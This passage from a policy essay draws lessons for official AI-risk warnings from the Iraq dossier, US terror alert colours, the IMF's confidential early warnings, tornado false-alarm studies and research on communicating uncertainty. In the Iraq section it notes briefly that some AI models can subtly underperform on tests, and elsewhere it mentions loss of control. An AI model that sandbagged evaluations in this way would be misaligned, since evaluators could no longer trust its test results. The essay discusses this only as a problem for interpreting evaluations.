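| Nuclear weapons | Iraq was pursuing a programme, though there was "very little intelligence" | Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |
| Nerve agents | Iraq could make sarin and VX within months, relying heavily on hidden ingredients | Iraq can make sarin and VX |
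| Speed of use | Weapons could be with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes | Iraq can deploy the weapons within 45 minutes of an order |

The dossier's individual statements mostly matched earlier assessments, but it omitted the warnings about how little intelligence supported them. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of the intelligence in 2004. He found no deliberate distortion but called the missing warnings a serious weakness, according to his statement in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). He also thought it was a mistake to publish the dossier in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name, because this led readers to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

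Butler recalled that people at first found the dossier "cautious, even dull". It became notorious only after troops entered Iraq and found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. A government that leaves out caveats may therefore face no consequences for months, and those consequences may fall on the officials who write the next warning. Gaskarth (2020) argues in *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust* that low trust in intelligence has affected Britain's response to crises ever since, including the war in Syria and the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury.

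The dossier also made its errors harder for the government to correct. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) found that the government used the dossier's claims as the standard for judging Iraq's statements and the work of UN weapons inspectors. Officials treated Iraq's denials as further proof of concealment. Neither the JIC nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons, even when inspectors found little.

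Officials who assess AI could make this mistake by reading a clean test result as evidence that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. Some models can indeed underperform subtly, just as Iraq had indeed deceived inspectors in the 1990s. But if officials count both good and bad results as evidence of danger, they learn nothing from the test. They can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which results would make them less worried.

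Some of the Iraq Inquiry's lessons concern wording. The dossier stated that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within one to two years if it obtained the necessary material from abroad, but did not state how likely Iraq was to obtain it. AISI's directors left a similar gap with the phrase "on the current course". The Inquiry also criticised the word "programme", which covered both a real effort to extend a missile's range and scattered activities that hardly amounted to a nuclear programme. "Loss of control" is similarly too broad when it covers both a deleted database and human extinction.

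The Inquiry's main recommendation was to separate the people who assess evidence from those who argue for a policy. Burnham partly followed this principle by releasing the directors' letter as they had signed it, including the words "highly uncertain". But he released it on the day he announced his new committee, so the public saw the assessment and the case for his policy together. The JIC changed its practice after Butler reported. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, its former chairman, Sir John Scarlett, told the Inquiry that the front page of every assessment now has a box setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

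The comparison between Iraq and AI has limits. Hardly anyone outside government could check the sources on Iraq, but independent researchers can test any AI model they can download or buy access to. An invasion based on a mistaken warning also cannot be undone, whereas a government that wrongly delays an AI model for two months can then allow its release. The Iraq case is most relevant where the evidence is secret, as with the American cryptography warning of December 2026.

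### Terrorism alerts that gave the public nothing to do

From 2002 the United States described the threat of terrorism with five colours, from green for low to red for severe. In practice the national level moved between yellow and orange. According to a 2004 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the level had risen and fallen five times in two years, and Americans saw no difference between a permanently elevated risk and a high one. Zuckerman, in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, counts 17 changes over the system's life.

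In July 2009 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a review of the department's colour-coded alerts. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the review's main finding, that the alerts served only one of their two audiences. The system worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and companies, which had worked out with the department what each colour required of them. The public learned that the danger had increased, but not where, from whom or what to do about it. CBS News reported that people who commented at the department's invitation compared the alerts to the boy who cried wolf.

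*Color Bind*, an article in the journal *International Security*, gives an explanation that fits both audiences. American national leaders can't order states and companies to take costly precautions just by changing a colour, so they have to persuade them. *Color Bind* identifies two ways to persuade them: share the information behind the alert, or build enough confidence in the system that people will act on the government's word. The colour system did neither, and it also lacked written, objective criteria for changing the level, according to Lawfare, so nobody outside government could tell whether officials applied a consistent standard.

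The department had already begun to target its alerts better in August 2004, when it raised the level only for financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended that alerts describe the nature, place and time of a threat and suggest protective measures. The 2009 reviewers wanted the same. They split evenly over whether to keep the colours, but agreed that the system, if kept, would need criteria for raising an alert. They also agreed that officials should be just as ready to lower an alert and then explain to the public what had happened.

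In January 2011, the government announced the end of its colour-coded terror alerts (Thomas and Ryan, 2011, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*). Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert under the replacement system has an expiry date, and officials must extend it if the danger continues. This reverses the old incentive, under which officials could be blamed for lowering the level if an attack followed but faced no penalty for leaving it unchanged.

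The new system had the opposite fault. Grossman (2015) found that it had issued no alerts in the four years since its launch. The lower alert level required a credible threat, and the higher level required a threat that was also specific and imminent. Perhaps no threat met either standard, but the public couldn't tell whether there was nothing to report or the standards were too high. A government that sets a very high threshold for AI warnings to avoid false alarms would leave its public with the same uncertainty.

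AI warnings have tended to show the same division between audiences. An IT department can act on the National Cyber Security Centre's advice about AI-assisted attacks, but the AISI letter gave ordinary readers no comparable advice, and there may be little a household can do about loss of control. Such a warning is in effect addressed to ministers and companies, and its public version matters mainly because voters can ask whether those ministers and companies responded.

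An AI alert level would also be harder to lower than a terrorism alert. Police can end a particular terrorist threat by arresting the cell, but AI capabilities seldom go away, particularly once anyone can download the model. A level based on capability alone would rise to the top and stay there, much as the colour-coded terrorism alerts stuck at yellow and orange. Officials could honestly lower it only if it also measured defences, such as how quickly operators repair flaws.

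### A warning for finance ministers only

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted someone to look for the next one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in difficulty, runs an Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The exercise looks for unlikely risks that would greatly damage the world economy, and gives national policymakers a basis for discussing what to do, according to Central Banking's *FSB and IMF 'animosity' claim rejected*.

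The results are confidential. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope* reported that officials first heard a full set behind closed doors in Istanbul in 2009. At a seminar there, Jean-Pierre Landau of the French central bank said that leaders who act too early against a possible bubble may damage growth, while those who wait may let the bubble grow too large. He called this a social choice and "not a technical choice", meaning that economists can estimate the risks but politicians have to decide which mistake they would rather make. Any threshold for AI requires the same kind of political decision.

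Finance has a special reason for secrecy, because a warning can cause the event it describes. If the IMF announced that a bank had a 10% chance of failing, depositors might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The IMF therefore discusses the most sensitive possibilities in private and publishes a more general analysis, the Global Financial Stability Report, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance*.

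The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* found that both products had become respected sources of insight, although the quality and impact of the IMF's financial monitoring as a whole were uneven. Confidentiality probably helped the exercise earn the confidence of a few dozen ministers and central bankers, since officials can speak more freely about a country's banks when they don't risk alarming its depositors. But outsiders cannot count the exercise's correct warnings, false alarms and missed crises, or tell whether officials ignored it.

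The argument that public warnings can cause the harm they describe is weak for most AI risks. Telling the public that a model may help attackers break into power grids does not make the model more capable. But news that AI has found a weakness in encryption can move markets and show attackers where to look, and a finding that AI is rapidly speeding up research at one company may push its rivals to automate faster. The IMF's division between private and public reporting would suit those cases, with the details given in a private briefing and the general danger described publicly, but it gives little support to keeping everything private.

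### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave out caveats because they fear that readers will trust a hesitant government less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a short text containing a statistic on a subject such as migration or global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and some were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. Participants then rated how certain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

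People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A numerical range had little effect, perhaps because it shows how far off the number could be, while readers told only that "there is some uncertainty" may imagine a much larger error.

AISI's directors were honest in calling their conclusion "highly uncertain", but this evidence suggests they would have kept more trust by also giving a range. METR did better by giving a range with its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. Officials cannot always give a range, and inventing one would repeat the error of the Reactor Safety Study. But officials who hold a rough belief, such as "somewhere between 5% and 30%", would probably lose little trust by publishing it.

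The experiments don't settle the matter for AI, because they tested mostly familiar facts about the present, while an AI assessment concerns an unprecedented future event on which experts differ enormously. Readers might take a range of 1% to 60% to mean that nobody knows anything. The researchers also measured trust within minutes of reading, so they could not measure what happens when a confident number later proves wrong, which is how the reactor study and the Iraq dossier damaged trust. If anything, that omission understates the case for stating uncertainty.

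### What false alarms do to people's behaviour

When a catastrophe is rare, most alarms are false even if the indicator is good. Whether that matters depends on how people respond to the next alarm. The best field evidence on this comes from tornado warnings. In the United States, about three in four of these warnings have not been followed by a tornado, a share forecasters call the *false-alarm ratio*.

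In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar storms killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, which is a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

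Forecasters can't solve this by warning less often, because they would then miss more real tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the two effects were about equal, so accepting more of one to reduce the other would not have lowered casualties. Only better forecasts would help with both. For AI, this favours spending money on better tests over debating at length exactly where to set the warning threshold.

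Later evidence is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Respondents did not know how often warnings in their county had been false, and generally overestimated their accuracy. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether respondents said they took shelter. The earlier finding deserves more weight on behaviour because it is based on casualties, which reflect what people did, rather than on their own accounts. But the survey casts doubt on the simple explanation that residents keep count of false alarms and stop heeding warnings.

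*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants played officials deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer program advised the participants, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while modestly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

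Including a probability in a warning helps people see that a precaution can be sensible even if the event doesn't happen. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it untreated when it freezes costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. An official who is told only to "salt the roads" and then sees no ice will think the advice was wrong. An official who is told there is a 25% chance of ice will expect none on three such nights out of four, and can still see why salting was sensible. Officials could prepare the public for AI warnings in the same way, by explaining beforehand that most of the events they warn about won't happen and that the precautions cost little enough to be worth taking anyway.

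AI warnings differ from weather warnings in how long they last and what precautions they require. A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, people respond by going to the basement, and they soon learn whether it was right. Residents of some areas experience dozens of these warnings. A warning that AI could escape human control may remain unresolved for years, and the precautions may include delaying a product worth billions of dollars. The government issuing it will have few chances to show that its probabilities are accurate.

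A successful AI warning can also look like a false alarm. If companies strengthen their safeguards in response and no disaster follows, the public sees only that the predicted harm never came. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because sheltering from a tornado does not stop it. AI officials could reduce the problem by making intermediate predictions that precautions won't affect, such as which hacking tests the next models will pass, and publishing how often they were right. AISI has already supplied one such result, having wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network.

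### Telling people what to do

The 2009 reviewers based their advice to attach practical steps to every alert on experience and testimony, but survey evidence also supports it. In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) analysed a representative sample of American households. They found that households were more likely to have prepared for a disaster if they had received recommendations about what to do or had seen other people prepare. They concluded that officials should talk more about actions and less about the risk. A survey cannot prove that the advice caused the preparation, since people who already want to prepare may look for advice and remember it better.

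The National Security Agency's encryption advisory of December 2026 gave a clear instruction but did not name the cause. Confusion followed as readers tried to work it out, because the wrong cause implied a different remedy. A warning that withholds its evidence should therefore also state plainly which precautions remain sound, as the companies did three days later.

Instructions can also mislead when the evidence for them is poor. Emergency planners know that a cellar protects people from a tornado, but nobody has comparable evidence that any particular safeguards would contain a much more capable AI system. Presented with confidence, a list of steps could lead people to think the problem is solved. For loss of control, the useful instructions are mostly about finding out more, such as preserving logs, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access.

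### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023, British officials recorded the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

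The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. The objection therefore looks wrong about public opinion, at least in the short term. A warning about one danger of AI may even make the others easier to believe.

The result applies less directly to governments. A survey respondent can rate every risk as high, but a minister with one bill to introduce and 20 technical staff has to choose between risks. Testing the objection for governments would require comparing budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after a major warning. The participants also read headlines, not a warning signed by officials or read out by a prime minister. An official warning might carry more authority, or less among people who distrust the government. Because participants read only a few headlines once, the result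 can't show how they would respond to a new warning every few months.
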